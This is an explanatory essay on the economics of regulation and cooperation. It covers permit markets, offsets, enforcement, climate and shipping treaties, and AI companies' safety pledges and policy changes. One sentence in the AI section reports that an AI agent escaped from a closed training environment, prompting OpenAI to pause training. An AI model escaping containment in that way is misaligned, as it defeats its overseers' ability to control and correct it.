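The competitive loss disappears only if the rule binds everyone who sells to the same customers. If a foreign works can still sell cloth made without a filter at 100, the ten domestic works can't charge 106. In 2024 fifteen EU countries paid about 1,850 plants 5.52 billion euros towards the carbon costs in their electricity bills, because the plants compete with producers outside the EU's carbon permit system. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) shows that the EU and its partner countries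 gave away 497 million carbon permits in 2024 and auctioned 593 million. The free permits go mainly to industries that face the same competition. Since 2026 the EU has also made importers of goods such as steel and cement liable for a carbon charge.

Weak enforcement also brings back the loss. If one factory switches its filter off at night, it saves some of the 6 a roll and can undercut the others. So firms that comply willingly have a commercial reason to want inspectors, as well as the reassurance Levi described.

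### How fixed costs favour large firms

Some compliance costs are the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose each firm must also pay 50,000 a year for an audit. A firm that sells a million rolls a year pays 0.05 a roll, while one that sells 10,000 pays 5. If competition lets prices rise only enough to cover the large firm's costs, the small one loses almost half its profit of 10 a roll. A new firm, which usually starts small, may decide not to enter the market.

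A large established firm can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can happen even when a rule doesn't impose a fixed cost. Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's working hours, benefited the owners of steam-powered cotton mills. Mills that used water power had to run long hours when the river was high to make up for dry weeks, so the limits reduced their output more.

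Lawmakers also favour incumbents directly when they apply stricter rules to newcomers. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015) describes two examples from American power stations. Any coal-fired station built after September 1977 in effect had to install scrubbers, while older stations faced state limits that were often looser. When the government later handed out free sulphur dioxide permits, it based each unit's share on the fuel it had burned between 1985 and 1987, so stations that opened afterwards generally had to buy theirs.

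It can be hard to tell why a large firm supports a rule. An owner who wants a clean river and one who wants to bankrupt smaller rivals may lobby for the same law. When large companies support regulation, including AI laws, people often suspect them of trying to hurt smaller rivals. One clue is whether the firm accepts simpler requirements for small competitors. Whatever the firm's motive, the rule could still be worth having because it makes the river cleaner.

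Europe's carbon market shows that regulators can exempt many small plants while leaving out little pollution. In 2024, fifteen countries left 621 small plants out of the system to reduce paperwork, on condition that other measures limited their emissions. The number of exempted plants was about 7 per cent of the number the system covers, but they produced only 0.3 per cent as much pollution. Exemptions work less well where a small firm can do as much damage as a large one, as with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

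### A permit market with two firms

Permits can reduce the direct cost of meeting a target. Suppose two firms must cut their emissions by 100 tonnes between them. Firm A's first tonne costs 1 to cut, its second 2, and so on, so tonne number *a* costs *a*. Firm B has older equipment, and its tonne number *b* costs 3*b*. In total, firm A pays *a*²/2 and firm B pays 3*b*²/2.

| | Firm A cuts | Firm B cuts | Total cost of the cuts | Tonnes still to cut |
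| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each must cut 50 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Trading, with a strong penalty | 75 | 25 | 3,750 | 0 |
| Trading, with an expected penalty of 60 a tonne | 60 | 20 | 2,400 | 20 |

If each firm cuts 50 tonnes, the last tonne costs firm A 50 and firm B 150. Moving one tonne of cuts from B to A would save almost 100. Further moves save money until the last tonne costs both firms the same, which happens when *a* = 3*b*. Since *a* + *b* = 100, firm A cuts 75 tonnes and firm B cuts 25, and the last tonne costs each of them 75.

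The government can give each firm enough permits to cover its emissions after a cut of 50 tonnes and let the two trade, without knowing any of these costs. Firm B buys 25 permits from firm A for 75 each, or 1,875 in total. Including that payment, firm B spends about 2,810 instead of 3,750. Firm A spends more on cutting but earns the 1,875, so its net cost falls from 1,250 to about 940. The payment cancels out across the two firms, and their combined cost falls by 1,250.

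All this assumes that firms need the permits. Suppose the fine is 120 a tonne but the chance of getting caught is only half, so the expected penalty is 60. A self-interested firm won't pay more than 60 to cut a tonne or to buy a permit for it. Firm A stops cutting at 60 tonnes and firm B at 20, and together they emit 20 tonnes without permits. The total cost of 2,400 is low only because the firms have cut less.

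The fall in the permit price from 75 to 60 shows that cheating has become cheap, but a regulator could easily misread it as good news about the cost of cutting pollution. An expected penalty above 75 would make the cap binding again. So would a sense of duty worth more than 15 a tonne to both owners on top of the existing penalty, but the market does nothing to create one. Trading lowers the cost of meeting the cap, but firms still need some other reason to meet it.

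### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

In 1990 Congress set up the first large market of this kind, to reduce acid rain. Power stations received permits, called allowances, each covering one ton of sulphur dioxide. The dirtiest units joined in 1995 and nearly all the rest in 2000, under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. Companies could trade their allowances or save them for later.

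The enforcement was unusually strict. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, so companies had little chance of hiding any. The fine was 2,000 dollars for every ton without an allowance, and it rises with inflation. EPA (2025) puts it at 5,053 dollars for 2025 and 5,200 for 2026, and companies must pay it "without demand", so officials don't have to decide whether to pursue them. Under EPA's *40 CFR Part 77* (2015), the agency also deducts allowances to make up for the excess tons.

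Allowances sold for 273 dollars at the 2004 auction and peaked at a little over 1,200 in 2005, so complying was always cheaper than paying the fine. Schmalensee and Stavins report that compliance was nearly 100 per cent. Power stations' emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, even though they generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. About a third of the early cuts came from cheaper rail freight and would have happened anyway.

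According to EPA's *Progress Report* (2023), every facility in the programme also held enough allowances in 2022. That is much weaker evidence that the penalty works, because by then companies had little to gain from cheating. Other regulations had pushed emissions so far below the cap that allowances sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

Estimates of how much trading saved vary widely. Schmalensee and Stavins cite savings of between 15 and 90 per cent compared with various traditional regulations. Two forecasts of the annual saving after 2000 were 784 million and 1.92 billion dollars. Chan and colleagues modelled what companies actually did in 2002 and estimated that trading saved only 210 to 240 million dollars compared with a uniform emissions limit with the same total emissions.

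The forecasts were too high partly because companies were still using saved allowances in 2002. This let them emit 10.2 million tons and put off the most expensive cuts. They also installed more scrubbers than one of the forecasts had assumed. Some had little reason to look for the cheapest method, because regulators let them pass their costs on to customers.

Trading also changed where the pollution went. Companies in the sparsely populated West sold allowances to companies in the crowded East, where each ton harms more people. Chan and colleagues estimate that trading did 2.4 billion dollars more damage to health in 2002 than if each unit had relied on its own allowances. But the journal version of their study, *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, finds that health damage was 170 million dollars lower with trading than under a uniform limit. Whether trading harmed health therefore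 depends on which rule it is compared with. In the two-firm example, a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, which is true of carbon dioxide but not of sulphur dioxide.

The amounts in dispute are small next to the benefits of the cap. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimated benefits of 59 to 116 billion dollars a year, almost all from better health, against costs of 0.5 to 2 billion. Congress had worried mainly about forests and lakes, which recovered more slowly than expected.

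The allowance market eventually collapsed because the law changed. Buyers will pay for a permit only if they expect the government to keep requiring it. In 2005 the government issued a stricter rule that would have made allowances scarcer. A court struck it down on 11 July 2008, and the price fell from $315 to $115 that day. Later rules restricted trade between states, which removed most of the remaining demand.

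### The European carbon market

In the EU's carbon market, a firm that hands in too few permits owes 100 euros per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation. It must still hand in the missing permits, and the authorities publish its name. Permits mostly cost between 60 and 75 euros in 2024, so a firm that expects to get caught has no reason to fall short.

Few firms in the EU's emissions trading system are recorded as breaking its rules. In 2024 national authorities penalised 31 of the 8,704 power stations and factories in the system and 11 of the 393 aircraft operators. Eight countries could also imprison people who broke the rules at power stations and factories. Shipping companies joined that year, and Agence Europe reports that they handed in more than 99 per cent of the permits they owed by the deadline, though at first they had to cover only 40 per cent of their emissions.

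These figures count missing permits, so they don't measure how honestly firms reported their emissions. Only about 3 per cent of plants measure emissions continuously, as the American stations do. The others mostly calculate them, for instance from the fuel they burn, because measuring takes money and expertise that many smaller operators lack. Independent verifiers check every report, but the authorities' own checks vary widely. In 2024 the Netherlands analysed all its plants' reports in detail, while Sweden analysed 5 per cent. Fuel use is hard to hide, though, because the supplier records the sale, much as an employer records the wages it pays.

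Emissions from power stations and factories in the EU carbon market have fallen by about half since 2005. Emissions covered by the market fell by another 1.3 per cent in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. Much of the fall would have happened without the market, because governments also subsidised wind and solar power. In a 2023 study, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared plants in the market with similar plants outside it and estimated that the market cut emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012. They found no harm to firms' profits or employment. Permits were cheap for much of that period and many were free, so the result may not hold at today's prices.

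Like the American market, the EU carbon market is sensitive to politics. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, from the EU's financial regulator, ESMA, values trading in 2025 at 777 billion euros. Early in 2026, prices fell by 29 per cent in three months, partly because traders were reconsidering what the rules would be.

### Carbon offsets, where there is no cap

A company with no legal limit on its emissions can still buy carbon credits. Each credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else kept out of the air, for example by leaving a forest standing. The company can then subtract its credits from its own emissions and call itself carbon neutral.

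Under a cap, officials only need to compare a firm's emissions with its permits. But the value of a credit depends on what would have happened without the payment, which nobody can observe. Suppose a landowner sells credits for saving 100 hectares of forest but would have felled only 16 without the payments. Then 84 per cent of the credits are for forest that would have stood anyway, and a company that emits 100 tonnes and buys 100 of these credits still adds a net 84 tonnes to the air. The landowner earns more by exaggerating, and the buyer gets cheaper credits. The project pays the certifier, who may not want to lose the business. The people harmed by the extra carbon take no part in the deal.

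Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024 on projects that had issued carbon credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real cuts in emissions. The share was 68 per cent for projects that destroyed HFC-23, an industrial gas that factories can measure, 25 per cent for those that prevented deforestation and 11 per cent for those that provided cleaner cooking stoves. They found no statistically significant cuts from Chinese wind farms or from changes in how American owners managed their forests.

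An earlier study of forest projects, by Thales West and colleagues in 2023, had even more pessimistic results. It estimated that only about 6 per cent of the expected credits from eighteen projects with enough data would represent real cuts. Verra, the largest certifier, disputes how the study chose forests for comparison. Neither side can settle the matter completely, because no method can observe what the landowners would otherwise have done.

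The contrast with permit markets is only partly between voluntary and compulsory schemes, because compulsory schemes can accept credits too. Some of the credits in Probst's review came from a United Nations programme, and until 2020 the EU let firms use certain credits from that programme in place of some of their permits. A regulator can fine every firm that falls short and still miss its target if it accepts credits for cuts that never happened.

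### How much enforcement is worth paying for

Becker's analysis of crime implies that a government should usually leave some offences unpunished, because catching the last few offenders costs more than it is worth. In 1970 George Stigler made the same argument about law enforcement in general. Suppose 160 firms would break a rule if nobody checked. Each violation does 30 of harm and complying costs a firm 10, so preventing a violation is worth 20. An inspector costs 300 a year, and each additional one halves the number of violations.

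| Inspectors | Violations left | Value of the violations that the last inspector prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 800 |
| 3 | 20 | 400 |
| 4 | 10 | 200 |

The government should hire three inspectors, which leaves 20 firms, one in eight, breaking the rule. A fourth would prevent ten more violations but cost society 100 more than it gained. Cheaper detection would justify more enforcement. If a chimney monitor did an inspector's work for 50 a year, the government should buy five, which would leave only 5 violations.

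The calculation leaves out effects on honest firms. They may stop complying if they see 20 others getting away with violations, in which case the fourth inspector could be worth more than 200. But inspections also take up honest firms' time, which the government's budget doesn't include.

Some violations may be too dangerous to tolerate. If each one did 100,000 of harm instead of 30, the same arithmetic would justify fifteen inspectors and leave about one violation every two hundred years. Near-perfect compliance would then be worth the cost of the inspectors, but hiring more of them may not achieve it, because accidents and violations by determined offenders don't halve with each new inspector.

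Penalties also deter much less in these cases, because a laboratory with assets of 1 million can't pay for an epidemic that does 100 billion of damage. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that when those who cause harm can't pay for it, the state has more reason to regulate them beforehand. Governments therefore license nuclear reactors before they start up, instead of waiting to fine the owners after a meltdown.

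An epidemic also cannot be undone. But when a power station emits too much sulphur dioxide, the EPA can deduct the excess from the station's future allowances and keep total emissions close to the cap over time.

Enforcement should still have limits. Closing every virus laboratory would prevent leaks, but the world would also lose the vaccines that some of them develop. Because a large enough harm can justify almost any enforcement budget, the estimate of the harm needs as much checking as the inspectors' expenses.

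## Agreements between states with no enforcer above them

No authority can license governments the way a government licenses a dangerous laboratory. Hobbes, who wanted a ruler to compel everyone, saw that rulers themselves faced one another like gladiators with their weapons drawn. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties let members leave after giving notice. A state that dislikes a penalty can therefore stay out or leave, which a taxpayer can't easily do. This makes treaties on costly collective problems the hardest test of whether cooperation can work without an enforcer.

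An agreement between states lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each state prefers to comply even though no outside authority can force it to. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries can belong to such an agreement.

### Why only four of ten join

Suppose ten countries each decide whether to make one contribution. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and returns 0.3 to each of the ten, as in the game with the tripled fund. If *k* countries contribute, each contributor gains 0.3*k* − 1 and each of the other countries gains 0.3*k*. Countries that sign an agreement contribute only if contributing benefits them as a group.

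1. Three members would lose 0.1 each, so an agreement of three does nothing.
2. Four members gain 0.2 each.
3. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by carrying on, so they stop. The country that left ends with 0 instead of 0.2, so nobody leaves.
4. A fifth country would gain 0.5 by joining but gets 1.2 by staying out, so nobody joins.

Four is the only stable size. Six of the ten countries free ride, and together the ten gain 8 out of a possible 20.

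An agreement among all ten countries would give each 2.0, but a country that left would get 2.7. The other nine could threaten to stop contributing if anyone left. But they would still gain 1.7 each if they kept contributing, so carrying out the threat would hurt them, and the country thinking of leaving knows this.

In general, the stable number of members is the cost of a contribution divided by its return to the contributor, rounded up. The agreement therefore shrinks as contributions become more valuable.

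| Return to each country per contribution | Stable number of members | Total gain | Gain if all ten contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

With a return of 0.6, two countries gain by contributing together, and the other eight can benefit without contributing. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements tend to achieve little in the cases where full cooperation would achieve the most. He assumes that countries consider only their payoffs from this one problem. A country that also needs the others for trade or defence has more to lose by leaving the agreement.

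### Testing the agreements on students

Barrett's model also assumes that members do what they promised. *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) drops that assumption. Students played in groups of ten that changed every round, and each could see how many others had joined before deciding whether to join. In some versions of the game, members had to contribute once enough players had joined. In another, they could break their promise, but an enforcer checked each member with 80 per cent probability and fined those it caught cheating. Members paid for the enforcer, so an agreement needed more members to be worthwhile.

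| Version | Members needed | How often an agreement formed | Average number of contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members can't cheat | 3 | 96% | 4.1 |
| Members can't cheat, and contributing costs more | 6 | 62% | 3.8 |
| Members can cheat, and pay for an enforcer | 6 | 54% | 2.5 |

Contributions fell when members had to pay for enforcement, although theory predicted they would rise from three to six because six members had to join before anyone gained. Agreements formed in only about half the rounds, and members broke their promises 31.6 per cent of the time, even though the expected fine of 4.8 was larger than the 4 they gained by cheating. Real treaties rarely have an enforcer nearly as strong.

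McEvoy and colleagues then required all ten players to join before the agreement could take effect. Members cheated about as often as before, but agreements formed significantly more often and total contributions rose. This rule makes joining resemble the sea-wall problem, because anyone who stays out blocks the agreement and loses the benefit they hoped to get without contributing.

States would find the rule hard to copy. The experimenters cancelled the agreement automatically if anyone refused, but nine real countries that could each gain 1.7 would be tempted to go ahead without the tenth. The rule also gives every country a veto, including one that would prefer no agreement.

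### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Three environmental treaties dealt with the same difficulty in different ways. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer from chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The other two address climate change.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
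| What members must do | Cut and eventually end production of the chemicals | Rich countries keep emissions within fixed limits | Set their own targets and report progress |
| Cost of staying out | Members won't trade the chemicals with outsiders | None | None |
| Penalty for a breach | Members can suspend trade rights and aid | Make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period | None |
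| Help for poorer countries | A fund for the extra costs, and a ten-year delay | Payment for projects that cut emissions | Promised finance with no fixed shares |

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. The Kyoto Protocol was much less successful. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when its emissions were far above its limit. The penalty for exceeding a limit was weak, because a country could escape it by refusing to accept a limit for the next period. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

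The Paris Agreement, like the recent international declarations on AI, has no penalties, and nearly every country joined it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, while the agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C. This roughly fits Barrett's model, in which states join in large numbers only when joining commits them to little.

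### Why did Montreal succeed?

Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade restrictions. Suppose each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.2 in the ten-country game. Once four countries have joined, the ban costs an outsider 0.8, more than the 0.7 it saves by not contributing. A fifth country therefore joins, which raises the ban's cost to the other five, until all ten have joined. Members then no longer lose trade by enforcing the ban, because there are no outsiders left. If each refusal cost an outsider only 0.1, eight countries would have to join before the ninth wanted to.

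Self-interest is another explanation. In the late 1980s, the EPA estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of more than a trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. On those figures, the largest economy had no collective problem to overcome, a situation Heckathorn calls the privileged game. No comparable estimate showed benefits so far above the costs for cutting carbon dioxide unilaterally.

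A third view, argued in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*, is that pollution and similar harms usually fall only after somebody invents an alternative that people want anyway. In Pittsburgh, for example, smoke was declining before the city passed a smoke law in 1941, and most of the later decline came from the switch to natural gas and diesel trains. The essay concedes that leaded petrol was different, because governments had to force the change. One reader objected that eliminating CFCs took political action as well as substitutes.

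The chemical company DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes for CFCs around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The main replacement for refrigerators cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced, so manufacturers had little reason to switch without a rule. But the substitutes made the rule easier to strengthen. The Montreal Protocol originally required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and governments moved to a complete phase-out as substitutes became available.

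Technology that lowers costs can shrink an agreement. If contributing costs 0.5 in the ten-country game instead of 1, the number of countries in a stable agreement falls from four to two. At 0.25, each country gains by contributing alone, so they don't need a treaty. The hope in the essay is that cheap solar power will make a treaty on carbon emissions unnecessary in the same way. Another reader pointed out, though, that decades of government research and subsidies helped make solar power cheap.

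Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there is only one Montreal Protocol to study. The trade restrictions best explain why countries with little to gain from acting alone also joined. It is much less clear that they would have worked if giving up CFCs had been as expensive as giving up coal was in 1997.

### Do states keep their promises?

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states comply with most of their treaty obligations most of the time, and that sanctions play little part in this. Governments usually sign treaties that suit them, and their officials then follow the rules routinely. When a state falls short, the cause is often vague treaty wording, a lack of money or administrators, or the time that change takes. The Chayeses therefore recommended reporting, discussion and practical help over punishment, much as Ayres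 and Braithwaite's inspector begins with persuasion, at the base of the pyramid.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. Suppose a country loses 0.1 in reputation by breaking a promise. In the ten-country game, it will keep a treaty that requires a tenth of a contribution, since cheating would gain it only 0.07, but break one that requires a whole contribution, since cheating would gain it 0.7. If governments foresee this and sign only treaties of the first kind, compliance will be perfect and reputation will seem to be enough to secure it.

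The Kyoto Protocol fits this argument well. The countries that remained bound by emissions limits until the end of the first commitment period all met them on paper, some by buying credits from abroad. Russia and Ukraine met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Compliance would have been expensive for Canada, which withdrew from the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol is better evidence for the Chayeses' argument. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours announced that they couldn't stop using CFCs on time, and they plainly lacked the money to convert their factories. Other members paid for much of the conversion, and Russian production ended in 2000. But those members also put pressure on Russia by restricting its exports of the chemicals and making the aid depend on progress.

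Treaties also rely on coercion inside each country. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected and prosecuted factories, and emissions fell. No authority above China enforced the treaty, but Chinese officials could punish the factory owners.

Both sides can be right about different treaties. Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument about treaties that are hard to comply with, because the Chayeses' high compliance rates come largely from treaties that were easy to follow.

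### A tariff on outsiders

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club". Its members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. In Nordhaus's model of fifteen regions, voluntary agreements without a tariff collapsed to almost nothing. At a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At 100 dollars a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff didn't bring in all of them.

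The club still has a weak point. An outsider might retaliate with its own tariff, and the model doesn't allow for that.

A uniform tariff like this is coercion in the working sense, not just an offer of membership, because it threatens to make outsiders worse off than they are now unless they change their policy. Members would also be doing more than declining to trade on favourable terms, as merchants do when they refuse to deal with a cheat. Most countries have promised one another in trade treaties not to discriminate in this way, so the tariff would leave outsiders worse off than they were entitled to be. Nordhaus accepted that countries would have to change trade law to permit it. The tariff may still be justified even though it is coercive.

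The EU's carbon charge on imports is milder. It depends on the emissions from making each product, so a foreign producer pays roughly what a European one would. If the baseline is equal treatment, the charge removes an advantage and threatens nobody, but it leaves exporters worse off than they were under last year's terms of trade. The Council of the EU's press release *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the charge as a tool both to stop production moving to places with laxer rules and to promote decarbonisation worldwide. The second aim is closer to Nordhaus's.

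The EU's carbon border charge, CBAM, already applies, but importers will not start buying certificates for goods brought in during 2026 until 1 February 2027, according to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026). On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen CBAM.

Foreign governments have a reason to introduce their own carbon prices, because the EU lowers its carbon border charge for exporters who have already paid a carbon price at home. A government that introduces one keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the new rules explicitly cover Turkey's carbon market. Chinese exporters can expect only very small discounts, because China gives away most of its emissions permits.

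The pressure on China is modest. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that Chinese exporters will owe 1.385 billion euros a year by 2034, or 935 million after allowing for higher prices in Europe. That is about 0.2 per cent of what the EU buys from China each year, far below the tariffs in Nordhaus's model. China could also avoid much of the charge without cutting emissions. The flat steel that the charge covers is only 0.8 per cent of the country's output, so producers could send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder estimates that exporters would make a net gain of 147 million euros if they did this across all the goods covered.

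### The shipping deal and threats against it

Ships produce nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft fuel standard with a price on emissions above set limits. Enforcement is unusually practical in shipping because ports can inspect and detain foreign ships, including those from countries outside the treaty.

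The American government threatened countries that supported the deal. In August 2025 Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues called the deal a global carbon tax in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025) and warned other members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". According to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), the threats included sanctions and visa restrictions. In October governments voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some of the 57 had supported the deal in April.

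A threat can break up an agreement as easily as it can hold one together. In the ten-country game, four members gain 0.2 each, so an outsider that can reduce each member's payoff by 0.3 makes their agreement a loss. A credible threat to reduce each country's payoff by 1.8 would stop all nine of the others from contributing together, and the outsider would lose nothing if the threat worked.

The vote doesn't prove that threats changed the result. *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, a University College London analysis reposted by India Shipping News, calls American and Saudi pressure central but not the full explanation. Some governments may have had real doubts about the cost. Supporters also needed more than a bare majority, because states with over half the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing.

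Governments met again in December 2026 and, instead of voting on the plan, agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The IMO's secretary-general argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

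Seeking unity has already weakened the proposed rules. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline reopens the emission targets and would let companies that miss them invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund. Companies could earn a return on those investments, so missing the targets might be profitable. The United States wants a voluntary reward scheme, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

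Many shipowners want a binding global rule, for much the same reason that the dye works' owner wanted a law on filters. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on one before the December meeting. Shipowners also fear a patchwork of regional charges. The EU already makes ships pay for half their emissions on voyages between its ports and the rest of the world, whatever flag they fly, and it can bar a company's ships if the company repeatedly fails to pay. The EU can do this without the IMO's consent because it controls the ports.

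## Pledges and laws for AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models talk about safety in much the same way as the many shipowners who want a fuel rule that binds every ship. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and holding it back until its safeguards work takes time, during which customers can move to a rival. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

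Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose four developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 7.8 per cent a year. If one developer pauses and its own risk drops to zero, the total falls to 5.9 per cent. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other three by about a third, to more than about 2.7 per cent. That might happen if the paused company was doing most of the industry's safety research, or if its former customers' money let rivals train new models faster. But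 it is far from obvious that the rise would be that large, and a company that merely wanted to keep selling would also have reason to argue that pausing would increase the risk.

A company can also pause alone, at least briefly. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). But in October its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for others to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

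### Promises to the White House and to voters

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, labeling AI-generated images and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 52 per cent, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

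A company could score zero even if it guarded its weights, because Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own publications and counted silence as failure. Most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its security. Some of the zeros went to companies that build few models of their own.

The method can also produce generous scores. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks because they didn't make any. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. None met the indicator about helping citizens to understand the technology.

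The scores don't measure how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour, because nobody knows what each company would have done without them. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. But the members include the best-known developers, which had more reason to publish safety work anyway, so selection bias could explain the gap.

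A pledge about elections had similar results. In February 2024, 27 technology companies made eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content about elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviews what they reported to a US senator, on the pledge's website and to the centre itself. On average, companies' reports covered 66 per cent of the commitments. Only 12 of the 27 answered the centre's request. The centre accepted every claim without checking it, and the pledge gave outsiders no way to audit the signatories, so real compliance could be higher or lower than reported.

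### How companies rewrote their safety policies

Anthropic's own policy, first published in September 2023, was a stronger promise than anything in the White House pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if its models approached a new level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

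Anthropic then loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams less time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard, which it began using that month, need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that so few employees could steal the weights that they hardly affected the risk. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes also made the policy cheaper to follow, and Anthropic's board could approve them without asking anyone who might bear the risk.

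The largest change came in February 2026, when the company dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
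- Governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. The research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Competition also played a part. Semafor reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its word.

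The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some cases. But many of Anthropic's plans are now public goals, and the company grades its own progress toward them, much as members of Responsible Care once did.

Anthropic also says it met its 2025 standard at reasonable cost and has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which a pause hands the lead to careless rivals. It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it became very burdensome, much as Downs and colleagues would expect states to do with a demanding treaty.

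Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly nobody else will soon | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
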